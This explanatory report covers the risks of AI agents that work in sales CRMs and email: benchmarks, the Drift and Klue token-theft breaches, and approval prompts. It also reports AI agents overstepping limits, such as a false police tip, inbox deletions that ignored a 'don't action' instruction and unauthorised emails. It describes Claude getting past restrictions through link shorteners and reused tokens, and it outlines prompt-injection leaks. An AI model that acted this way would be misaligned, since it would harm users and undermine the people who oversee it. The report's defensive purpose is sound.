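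Data can also go out of date within a single task. Suppose the agent reads a deal's amount as $40,000 at the start of a long job. Ten minutes later a colleague corrects it to $46,000, and then the agent saves the whole record with the old figure. The correction is lost, although neither of them did anything that looked wrong. An agent can avoid most of these errors by fetching the record again just before saving and changing only the field it needs to.

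### Requests that leave too much open

A manager might ask an agent to "clean up the old leads". "Old" could mean created before last year or not contacted since spring, and "clean up" could mean label, merge or delete. A new employee would probably ask what the manager meant, but an agent may pick one reading and apply it to 3,000 records.

A list of forbidden actions covers only the actions that someone thought of. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending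 anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms in general. Claude came to a page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Claude could not retract the false tip. A spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), so the harm was small mostly by luck. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

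A sales agent could make a similar mistake while researching a prospect. It might fill in a "request a quote" form on the prospect's website to learn more, and the prospect's sales staff would then start calling about an order the agent's user doesn't intend to place.

### Restrictions that drop out of a long task

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but OpenClaw started deleting messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent stopped only when she shut down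 all the processes there.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue suspected that her main inbox was too large for it, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains how size could matter. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the context to continue, which is called context compaction. If the compressed version omits the user's restriction, the model continues without it.

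Compaction is the likely cause, but Yue hadn't fully worked out what happened. Before the incident she had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she thought she might have missed one. OpenClaw later wrote that it had violated her rule, but a model can produce a plausible confession whatever caused the error.

Accounts also differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes the agent as having "tried" to delete them. Yue's post, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, so it probably deleted some messages. It is unclear whether she got them back.

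An AI sales agent could lose a restriction in the same way. Suppose a representative starts a long batch of follow-ups by telling the agent not to write to Acme, because the two companies are in a legal dispute. Forty tool calls later, the compressed context might include only the goal of writing to the contact on every open deal. Acme has an open deal, so the agent could write to it. Manus's technique of rewriting a to-do list would help if the list included the restriction as well as the goal. A trial on a small account may not reveal the problem, because the context never fills up.

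### Blocks that the agent works around

Suppose HubSpot blocks an agent from updating a deal because it belongs to the user's colleague. The agent should stop and tell the user, but it might instead create a second deal for the same sale in the user's name. The user has permission to create deals, so HubSpot allows it, and the company's forecast now counts the sale twice.

An agent's ability to recover from errors can also lead it to work around a refusal. The model receives a refusal as text, just like the error message for a misspelt field name, and has to distinguish the two so that it doesn't look for another way after a refusal.

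Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude failed to stop. Besides submitting a sensitive form, as in the police case, Claude did three kinds of thing:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
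- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Claude reused access tokens. The link-shortening cases matter most for a sales team because vendors limit which web addresses an agent can open partly to keep customer data from leaking. An agent that gets around the limit while researching a prospect weakens that protection, even without an attacker.

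Some of the cases involved websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement of the harm.

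In rare instances described in an earlier Anthropic report, Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Sending emails is closer to sales work, although these instances came from coding and from work in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

Agents seem to work around restrictions rarely in any single step, but they take many steps. Anthropic's monitoring found that a later model, Mythos Preview, circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the model's documentation. If each step in a 50-step task carried a 0.01% risk, about one task in 200 would include a workaround. A sales team's rate could be higher or lower, since its agents would use other tools and face other restrictions.

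### How often agents get CRM work wrong

None of these incidents happened in a sales team. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent damaging a CRM, or sending a customer the wrong email, purely by mistake. Claude can now send Gmail messages without approval if the user allows it. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, an AI-generated summary, lists no incidents from that feature. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because a company has little reason to announce that it sent someone the wrong price, and it may assume that the employee whose account sent the message made the error.

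Tests with invented companies give a better idea of how often agents fail. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce accounts with artificial data, one for a company that sold to businesses (29,101 records) and one for a company that sold to consumers (54,569 records). Most of the CRM professionals who tried the accounts found them realistic. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, gave agents 19 kinds of task, such as routing a customer's complaint, drawing lessons from sales calls and spotting products in a quote that don't work together.

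The best agent, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 58% of the time at the consumer company when it got the whole request at once. In a second version, a simulated user gave out the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for what it lacked. The highest success rate in this version was 35%, at the business company. In nine of the 20 Gemini failures the researchers examined, the agent never obtained all the information it needed. The manager with the old leads would have the same problem if the agent didn't ask what she meant.

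Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents would refuse requests for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number or order details, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added explicit rules about confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of single requests, but its success on legitimate customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. The low refusal rates probably overstate how much the agents would have leaked, because an agent that looked for the information and failed to find it could still count as not refusing.

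All of those models are now old, and the agents could only look things up. On 2 December 2026, Salesforce researchers published *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a more demanding test in which agents change records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* gave 16 agents 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including sales, marketing and customer support. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement. The requirements could cover its actions and their order, its reply, the final state of the records, and things it had to leave alone.

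| | CRMArena-Pro | CRM-Agent-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2025 | December 2026 |
| What agents could do | Search records and reply | Search and change records, and reply |
| Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Best overall score | 58% with one request, 35% in conversation | 84% in conversation |
| Lowest overall score | 19% with one request, 15% in conversation | 64% in conversation |

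The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the difference between 35% and 84% doesn't measure progress. The newer test also didn't include the most capable current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Its most useful finding for a sales team is that an agent's reply can look right even when the run has failed, so a representative who reads only the closing message would miss the failure. In one run, the agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across all the agents, about 12% of the runs with an acceptable reply still failed, 650 in all.

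In 508 of those 650 runs, the agent skipped a required operation or didn't repeat it often enough. In 399, some of which also had missing operations, it gave a tool the wrong details. The agent changed a record it was supposed to leave alone in only three runs. This suggests that agents more often leave work undone than damage something else, although the researchers checked for such damage in only 45 of the 555 tasks.

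Results varied by type of work. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks, though that is too few to show that it is reliable at sales. The average score in customer support was 56%. Results also varied when the same agent repeated a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 86% over three rounds but passed only 78% of the tasks in all three, so a company can't assume that an agent that completes a task once will do so again.

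### What can be undone

How much a mistake costs depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. A sales agent's usual actions differ greatly in this:

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Delete the draft | Nothing, if nobody sent it |
| Label a message | Remove the label | A missed reply, if a colleague relied on the label |
| Edit one record | Restore the earlier value | Decisions that people made from the wrong value |
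| Edit records in bulk | Restore an earlier copy of the data | Gaps, if the restored copy wipes out colleagues' later work |
| Delete mail or records | Recover them from the trash or a backup | Permanent loss, if neither still has them |
| Publish a web page | Correct it or take it down | Visitors who read it, and copies elsewhere |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The original, in the recipient's inbox |

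An agent's deletions may be recoverable or permanent, depending on its access. Claude can archive Gmail messages or move them to the trash but can't delete them permanently, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, so a user who notices in time can get them back. An agent with full access to Gmail can delete messages permanently. An agent may also act too quickly for a person to step in. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026.

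A bulk edit can be harder to repair than a deletion. If an agent assigns 3,000 leads to the wrong representatives, no record is missing, so people may not notice the mistake for a week. By then the representatives will have added notes and changed some of the leads. Restoring a backup from before the edit would erase that work, so someone may have to separate the good changes from the bad by hand.

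An edit that looks reversible can also trigger an action that can't be undone. Many companies set up their CRM to email a customer automatically when a deal reaches a certain stage. If the agent mistakenly marks Acme's deal as won, Priya at Acme might receive a welcome message and an invoice. A colleague can move the deal back in seconds, but that won't recall the email.

### What a sent email can disclose or promise

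Agents can give information to the wrong person even when nobody has asked for it. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an assistant called Muse told a user two strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing.

The sample request in Manus's guide could lead to a similar mistake, because several customers' terms can be in the same context while the agent drafts each follow-up. To write to Priya, the agent has to use only Acme's notes. If it takes a sentence from another customer's notes, it may tell Priya about that customer's 15% discount. The risk probably grows in a long batch, where Manus's agent tended to copy its own earlier steps.

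A correction wouldn't undo much of this harm. Priya could still ask for the same discount, and the other customer might have a contract that requires the company to keep its prices confidential. Engadget points out that when an agent sends a message without showing the user a draft, the recipient is likely to find the mistake first.

An email can also commit the company to something. Suppose Priya asks whether last year's price still applies, and the agent finds an old quote and replies that it does. She plans her budget around that answer. The company might argue that the agent made a mistake, but Air Canada tried a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal and lost (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Its website chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was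 responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information that someone reasonably relied on, and didn't decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Still, a company would find it even harder to disown a message from its representative's address than one from a chatbot. Its better defence against Priya would be that she had no good reason to rely on the answer, for instance because the old quote had an expiry date.

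## What happens if the company holding the access tokens is hacked or sold?

Anyone who steals the access tokens an agent vendor stores can read its customers' CRM records and email without needing a password or manipulating the model. Thieves took data this way from customers of two sales-software companies, Salesloft in August 2025 and Klue in June 2026. If the vendor is sold, the risk is smaller, but the tokens usually go with the company, as they probably did when Manus joined Meta and when it later left.

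### Why a stolen token works

A representative who connects an agent to Gmail or HubSpot signs in with her password and perhaps a code from her phone. The token proves that she passed those checks, so the service doesn't repeat them. The service still applies the token's scopes and her own rights in the account, but it doesn't normally check who sent the request. Engineers call this kind of token a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it.

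Requiring a second factor for every request would make the agent nearly useless, because a task scheduled for six in the morning can't wait for someone to read a code off a phone. The agent's token therefore works without that check. According to VPN Central's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse*, a thief with the token may be able to act as the trusted application until somebody revokes it.

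A stolen access token soon expires, but a thief who also has the refresh token can keep obtaining new ones. This often requires the application's client secret as well. Because the vendor's servers use both the refresh token and the secret, a thief who gets far enough into them may find the two together.

A vendor's servers store tokens for all its customers in a form its software can use when nobody is signed in, so one break-in can open hundreds of companies' accounts. Criminals who steal passwords usually have to trick employees one at a time. The vendor's approval rules and its model's resistance to planted instructions can't stop a thief who has the tokens, because he uses his own software.

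### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and collect leads. Salesloft owned it, and customers could connect it to Salesforce, Slack and Google Workspace (the business version of Gmail and Google's other office tools).

The break-in started months before any customer data was stolen. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens for customers' connections.

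Mandiant, the Google incident response firm Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attacker had used GitHub personal access tokens, which let a developer's programs into GitHub without a password. The attacker had therefore used one kind of stolen token to get another. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, said a single token stolen from Salesloft had led to tokens for any organisation linked to Drift. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's September update did not explain how the attacker first entered GitHub or got from there into Amazon's cloud.

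*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the case (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft from Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker's software counted the records in each account and then exported large numbers of them, including records of customer companies, possible sales, users and support cases.

Google's analysts think the attacker mostly wanted further credentials rather than the customer records themselves, because he searched the exported text for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store data for analysis. A CRM isn't meant to hold credentials, but people paste them into support requests when something won't work. A thief who finds one can get into a system that Drift was never connected to.

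Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published an unusually full account of the attack. The attacker entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days learning how the company organised its support cases. They also checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

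Cloudflare searched the same text for its own credentials and found 104 tokens, which customers had presumably pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. But on 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's account, the attacker had tried to use a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where the attacker got it, but suggests another Drift victim as a possible source.

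Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended the thefts. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August, six days after its data was stolen. Until then, it had only a general notice from Salesloft and had no reason to connect that notice with its own systems.

The attacker also reached some mailboxes. Salesloft had at first told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident hadn't affected them. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had stolen Drift Email tokens and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were exposed, and the attacker couldn't use them to open other employees' mail. The software company Elastic found that the Drift Email connection had exposed one email account but that its Salesforce data was safe.

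Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both could be true, since Salesforce has a great many customers and Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing. But Cloudflare also describes hundreds of victims, so Salesforce's wording is probably the more misleading.

### Klue

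Klue sells "battlecards", short guides that help salespeople compete with rivals' products, and syncs them with customers' CRM data. Salesforce Ben reports that Klue has 500 companies as customers. The attacker compromised Klue as an integration, meaning software that connects other companies' systems, and stole the tokens it held. Klue offers AI features, but no AI agent's behaviour played a part in the attack.

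Two accounts of the break-in differ slightly. Huntress, a security company that was among the victims, published its findings on 18 June 2026. *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Huntress's finding that the attacker used an old credential, which Klue had made for a prototype integration and never switched off after abandoning the prototype. The attacker then added code to Klue's software that collected customers' tokens.

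Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) came later and is more specific. CrowdStrike, the security company Klue hired, found that the attacker had added the code with a previously compromised GitHub personal access token, but couldn't establish how the attacker got it. Huntress and CrowdStrike may be describing the same credential, or two that the attacker used one after the other. Klue's summary doesn't mention the prototype, but it reports that Klue has since banned personal access tokens, as Salesloft did after the Drift breach.

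Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) combines Huntress's findings with Datadog's own to reconstruct much of what happened next:

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The attacker collects tokens through Klue's integration service and starts to query customers' accounts |
| 12 | Salesforce warns Klue, which shuts down the affected software and cuts off access to Salesforce |
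| 13 | Klue revokes the OAuth credentials of all its customers and sends them a general alert |
| 16 | Extortion emails reach some of the victims |
| 17 | Salesforce disables the Klue app for everyone |
| 18 | Huntress publishes its account |
| 19 | The extortion group lists Klue on its leak site |

Customers couldn't tell from the 13 June alert which of them had lost data. Three days later, some Huntress staff received emails with the subject "top secret email" from a group calling itself Icarus, which gave them 48 hours to make contact. Huntress connected the group to the theft because the emails and the group's leak site gave the same contact details on a messaging app.

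Klue acted quickly once it knew of the theft, but attackers can take a lot of data in a day. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* reports that attackers made nearly 1,000 data requests within 15 minutes and stole data continuously for more than six hours in some networks. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so 1,000 requests could in principle extract two million records.

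To Salesforce, these requests appeared to come from an app the customer had approved. Datadog Security Labs could still tell them apart from ordinary requests because they came from unfamiliar internet addresses, carried the default label of a Python script, and often failed. An ordinary integration requests only the fields it needs, but the attacker's scripts requested as much as possible. Salesforce rejected some of these requests because a table was too large or the connected account didn't have permission to read it, so that account's permissions still limited what the attacker could take. In some accounts, the attacker had also used refresh tokens to keep access.

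Reports differ on which tokens the thief stole. Datadog names tokens for Salesforce and Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, gives a longer list that includes HubSpot, Slack and Google Drive. The thief may not have used every token he stole, and the victims' own statements mostly concern Salesforce. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) reports no direct impact on customers' recordings or transcripts.

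At least eight companies lost Salesforce data, including Huntress, Recorded Future and, according to its own *Security Advisory*, HackerOne. All three are security companies, so careful buyers can lose data this way too. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords or card details. RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* also lists among the stolen data the notes in which salespeople record their thoughts and next steps on a deal.

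John Snyder, who runs a company that uses Huntress, was unimpressed by what the thieves took. He told CRN, in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, that they seemed to have "a whole bunch of normal CRM data". That is a fair view for a customer whose name and phone number are in the file, but the theft is more worrying for the company that wrote the sales quotes. A rival could use them to undercut its prices, and a fraudster could use them to write a convincing email to a buyer.

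### Token theft compared with prompt injection

Token theft has so far done much more known damage to CRM data than prompt injection has. Criminals carried out the Drift and Klue thefts, and the victims confirmed them. The published injection attacks on Agentforce and Copilot were researchers' demonstrations, with no known victims.

Part of this difference may arise because token theft is easier to detect. A token thief leaves requests from unfamiliar IP addresses in the CRM's logs, and an extortionist contacts the victims, whereas a hijacked agent's searches look like its normal work. Integrations like Drift have also had years to spread through sales departments, while agents that read email and act on it are fairly new. Although the record is good evidence about the past two years, it is weaker evidence about the next two.

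The two attacks can also be combined. In the Cline case, the attacker apparently used planted text to steal a credential. An agent that can read its own vendor's secrets would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

A business choosing a vendor can't treat good scores on injection tests as evidence that the vendor stores its tokens safely, or a security assessment of the vendor's servers as evidence of how its model behaves.

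### Manus changes hands twice

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore, and its early backers reportedly included the Chinese company Tencent. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that no Chinese ownership would remain after the deal and that Manus would stop operating in China.

The Chinese government opened an investigation into the purchase in early 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *China would not let Meta keep Manus*, and in April it ordered Meta to undo the deal. At the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal memo that described Meta as "sunsetting" Manus. Manus was still adding Gmail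 features in June.

On 11 August, Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would become independent again and would delete everything some users had generated since the day Meta bought it. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back up their data, and could restore it from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to regulations in "specific jurisdictions" and denied that there had been a security incident. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026) reports that Manus did not name the jurisdictions or disclose how many users were affected. By early September, Manus was an independent company run by its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

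For affected customers, the problem was mostly interrupted service. They lost access for two days, and Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) reports that Manus had cancelled and refunded some of their subscriptions earlier in the month. Only the owner of a team account could make a backup that Manus would later accept. Websites that Manus had built and hosted for affected users also went offline until those users restored their data. If the sales team in the Priya example was affected, and Manus hosted the login site for the team's browser extension, the team would have lost the labels and customer details next to its email.

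Manus has published much less about the tokens. The clearest evidence is in its help centre, where Manus explains that restoring a backup also restores third-party connectors, but that the user has to switch each one back on. If switching on a connector takes the user through Google's or HubSpot's consent page again, the backup needs to hold only a list of connectors. If the connector works without that step, a usable token must have survived, either on Manus's servers or in the backup. If it is in the backup, a backup file on someone's laptop could be as sensitive as the token itself.

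Manus told unaffected users to carry on as usual and do nothing, so their connections probably survived both changes of owner. OAuth allows this because the user consents to an application, and a change of owner doesn't cancel that consent. A buyer may have promised in a contract or privacy policy not to look at customers' mail, but it still acquires the technical access along with the company.

Several things remain unknown:

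- whether anyone at Meta could reach the tokens while it owned Manus
- whether Manus replaced its client secrets or its users' tokens when it left
- whether it cancelled affected users' tokens with Google and HubSpot in August, or only deleted its own copies

Nothing published suggests that Meta or anyone else misused a token. The June separation isn't evidence either way. The reported measures kept Manus out of Meta's systems and Meta's staff off Manus's tools, but they don't show who could open Manus customers' accounts. A business that dislikes this uncertainty can disconnect its accounts when it hears of a sale and reconnect them afterwards if it trusts the new owner.

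### What disconnecting does

Revoking a token makes Google or HubSpot refuse it from then on, whoever presents it. Removing the connector in the vendor's settings deletes the vendor's copy of the token, but a stolen copy may keep working unless Google or HubSpot cancels it. After a breach, a company should therefore revoke the vendor's access in its own Google and HubSpot accounts as well.

A vendor can sometimes cancel the tokens for all its customers at once. Salesloft replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't cancel API keys, which are long-lived codes that a customer creates in one service and pastes into another, so customers who had connected Drift that way had to cancel each key themselves.

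Neither kind of revocation recalls data that has already been copied. When Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's products as a precaution, Salesloft told its customers they could keep working with the data it had last copied from their CRM. Its AI agents for researching accounts and personalising emails would keep using that data too. This helped customers during an outage they hadn't chosen, but if a customer disconnects because she no longer trusts a vendor, the vendor's agents could still use her records.

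| Step | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the connector in the vendor's settings | The vendor's use of the account | Any stolen token that the service still accepts, and data already copied |
| Revoke access at Google or HubSpot | Anyone's use of that token | Data already copied |
| Replace passwords and keys found in stolen records | Access to the systems they open | Whatever the thief took from those systems earlier |
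| Have the vendor delete its copies | Later leaks from those copies | The thief's copies, and any backups |

The synchronised database in the Priya example is a copy of this kind. If the sales team revoked Manus's access to HubSpot, new deals would stop arriving, but everything already copied about Priya and Acme would stay. The labels would keep appearing and gradually become wrong. Anyone who broke into the database could read it without a HubSpot token, and the access would not appear in HubSpot's logs. The team would have to delete the database separately, along with any backups and any past Manus tasks that quote customer records.

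## Does approval by a person before each action prevent harm?

Approval by a person prevents some harm, mainly from mistakes a reviewer can see in a message before it is sent. It does little to stop data from leaking while the agent is only reading, and it depends on people paying attention to prompts that they nearly always accept. Nobody appears to have published how often sales staff catch an agent's bad emails this way, so the closest evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents.

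### Where the products ask

In Manus's HubSpot guide, the agent shows its proposed changes and waits for confirmation before it creates a contact and a deal. It then shows a table of what it created and a link to HubSpot, so the user can also check the result. The follow-up emails need no confirmation step because the representative has to send them herself.

Claude's Gmail connector also left sending to the user until 18 August 2026, when Anthropic let it send, reply to and forward messages. Anthropic made approval the default but let users turn it off. Schoon explains in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that with approval off, the user still has to ask for a reply, but Claude can then write and send it without showing it to them first. The feature started on paid plans, and free users now have it too.

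According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude's tools for reading mail start on "Always allow", while the tools that change something, including those for replying and creating labels, start on "Needs approval". Users can change these settings at any time or block a tool completely.

Claude also has an Auto mode, which lets these actions go ahead without a prompt unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that the check "can miss risky actions". On the Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether members may skip approval, but a salesperson who connects a work inbox to a personal Claude account makes that decision alone.

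| Product | What waits for a person | Who can remove the step |
|---|---|---|
| Manus with HubSpot | Creating a contact and deal, in the guide's example | Not stated in the guide |
| Claude with Gmail | Sending, replying, forwarding and other changes, but not reading | The user, within limits set by the owner on Team and Enterprise plans |
| Google's Gmail MCP server | Actions that Google treats as sensitive, such as sending | Depends on user and administrator policies |

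### How Google's server went from drafts to sending

Google's Gmail server began as a tool for reading and drafting, and gained sending only in late 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What Google offered |
|---|---|
| 22 April | A developer preview of the Gmail server |
| 1 May | A public preview, with searching and drafting among the listed abilities |
| 9 August | Tools for searching, drafting and labelling, and none for sending |
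| 24 November | General release, with sending apparently still for partners only |
| 27 November | Documentation that includes sending, replying and forwarding |
| 4 December | The full set of tools, whichever supported sign-in method a developer uses |

The first date comes from Google's *Gmail API release notes*. Google opened the preview to all Workspace customers and developers on 1 May. As late as 23 November, Google's general guide to its MCP servers still listed creating drafts as what an agent could do with email. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release the next day, with "built-in user confirmations" and controls for administrators.

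Smith (2026) reported on 26 November in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the Gmail server still couldn't send email. The tools for sending existed, but Google reserved them for partners, according to its page on usage limits. Anthropic's connector could already send, so a large vendor's agent could email a customer, while an independent developer's agent with the same scopes could only save a draft.

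That difference seems to have disappeared within days. *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported the new tools on 27 November, and by 4 December Google's setup guide didn't mention partners.

Google handles approval through an MCP feature called form elicitation. When an agent tries to send an email, Google's server can return a form and hold the email until the user answers. The agent's application displays the form, so it has to support the feature. For applications that don't, Google offers a second address that provides only the tools and results that work without forms under its default policy.

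Google has its own approval step, which can still appear if a vendor removes its prompt. Google suggests that applications might relax their general prompts so that users don't have to approve the same action twice. A user's approval can't override an administrator's block.

These forms may soon apply to many more agents. Smith reports that from 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to access Gmail through Google's MCP servers. Manus's Gmail connector would presumably have to comply. Programs without AI, such as a script that copies CRM records, can keep connecting as they do now.

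### What a reviewer can catch

Approval works best when the reviewer can see the mistake and knows enough to recognise it. If the agent finds two contacts named Priya and addresses Acme's renewal quote to the wrong one, a representative who has dealt with Acme for a year will probably notice the unfamiliar company in the address. She would also notice if she had asked for a two-line reminder and the agent proposed attaching a spreadsheet of customer prices.

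A salesperson who reviews each email before the agent sends it can reject a wrong one without knowing what caused the mistake. The agent may have misread a record, or a stranger's email may have hijacked it. The salesperson only has to recognise that the email is wrong, whereas a filter for malicious text has to recognise the attack.

For approval to work, the prompt has to show the recipient's full address, anyone copied in, the names of the attachments and the complete text. If it only asks whether to reply to Priya, the representative can't check where the email is going or what it contains. These details should come from the action the agent is about to take rather than from the model's description of it, because a hijacked model could describe a forwarded contract as a routine reply. Google's server receives the actual request before it asks for approval, so it should be able to show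 the real recipient.

Some errors look correct even to a careful reader. If the agent copies a price from an expired quote into an email, the price may look reasonable to the sales representative. She would have to open the deal in HubSpot to find the mistake, and she uses the agent partly to avoid looking things up.

### What approval misses

With the default settings, Claude can search and read the mailbox without asking for approval. A prompt before sending an email wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, ShadowLeak or ReLeak, because the agent never tried to send one. The data leaked through images, web requests and other routes while the agent was working on an ordinary question.

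A company could require approval for reading too. Anthropic lets organisations do this, although their members may then be unable to open attachments through Claude. Google can also show a form when an agent accesses shared data. But an agent may read dozens of records to prepare one set of follow-ups, and the user would see only a request to open another email, without knowing whether it contained hidden instructions.

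A person can also approve a draft that looks fine but contains harmful details. With the hostile message in Priya's name, the representative sees an ordinary question about prices and a friendly answer. The answer's third paragraph mentions what two similar companies pay. She might catch this, but she can't see the hidden request, so she has little reason to be suspicious. If she is in a hurry, she may assume the agent took the figures from a public case study.

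An attacker can also split an attack into several actions that the reviewer approves separately. In the payment fraud described earlier, the filter that hides Acme's messages looks like inbox tidying, and the reply about an invoice looks routine unless the reviewer notices the new bank details.

Bulk changes are hard to review because there are too many to check one by one. An agent that reassigns 3,000 leads therefore shows a summary, perhaps with a few examples. If 1% of the changes are wrong, 30 leads will go to the wrong people. A manager who checks 20 leads at random has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of seeing an error. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check nearly 300.

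Mistakes in bulk work often follow a pattern, which can make them easier to catch. If the agent has taken "old leads" to mean every lead created before last year, a manager who sees that rule in the summary can reject it immediately, but a few typical examples would probably look fine to her.

### How people treat approval prompts

The best figures on user approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks before it edits files or runs many commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approved 93% of these permission prompts.

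A 93% acceptance rate doesn't show whether users were careless. Suppose five of every 100 proposed actions are harmful and a user rejects seven. She may have rejected all five harmful actions and two good ones, or she may have rejected seven good ones and approved all five harmful ones. To find out whether approval works, researchers would have to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users reject.

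Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users may have grown tired of prompts, but they may also have learned which tasks were safe to run without approving each action.

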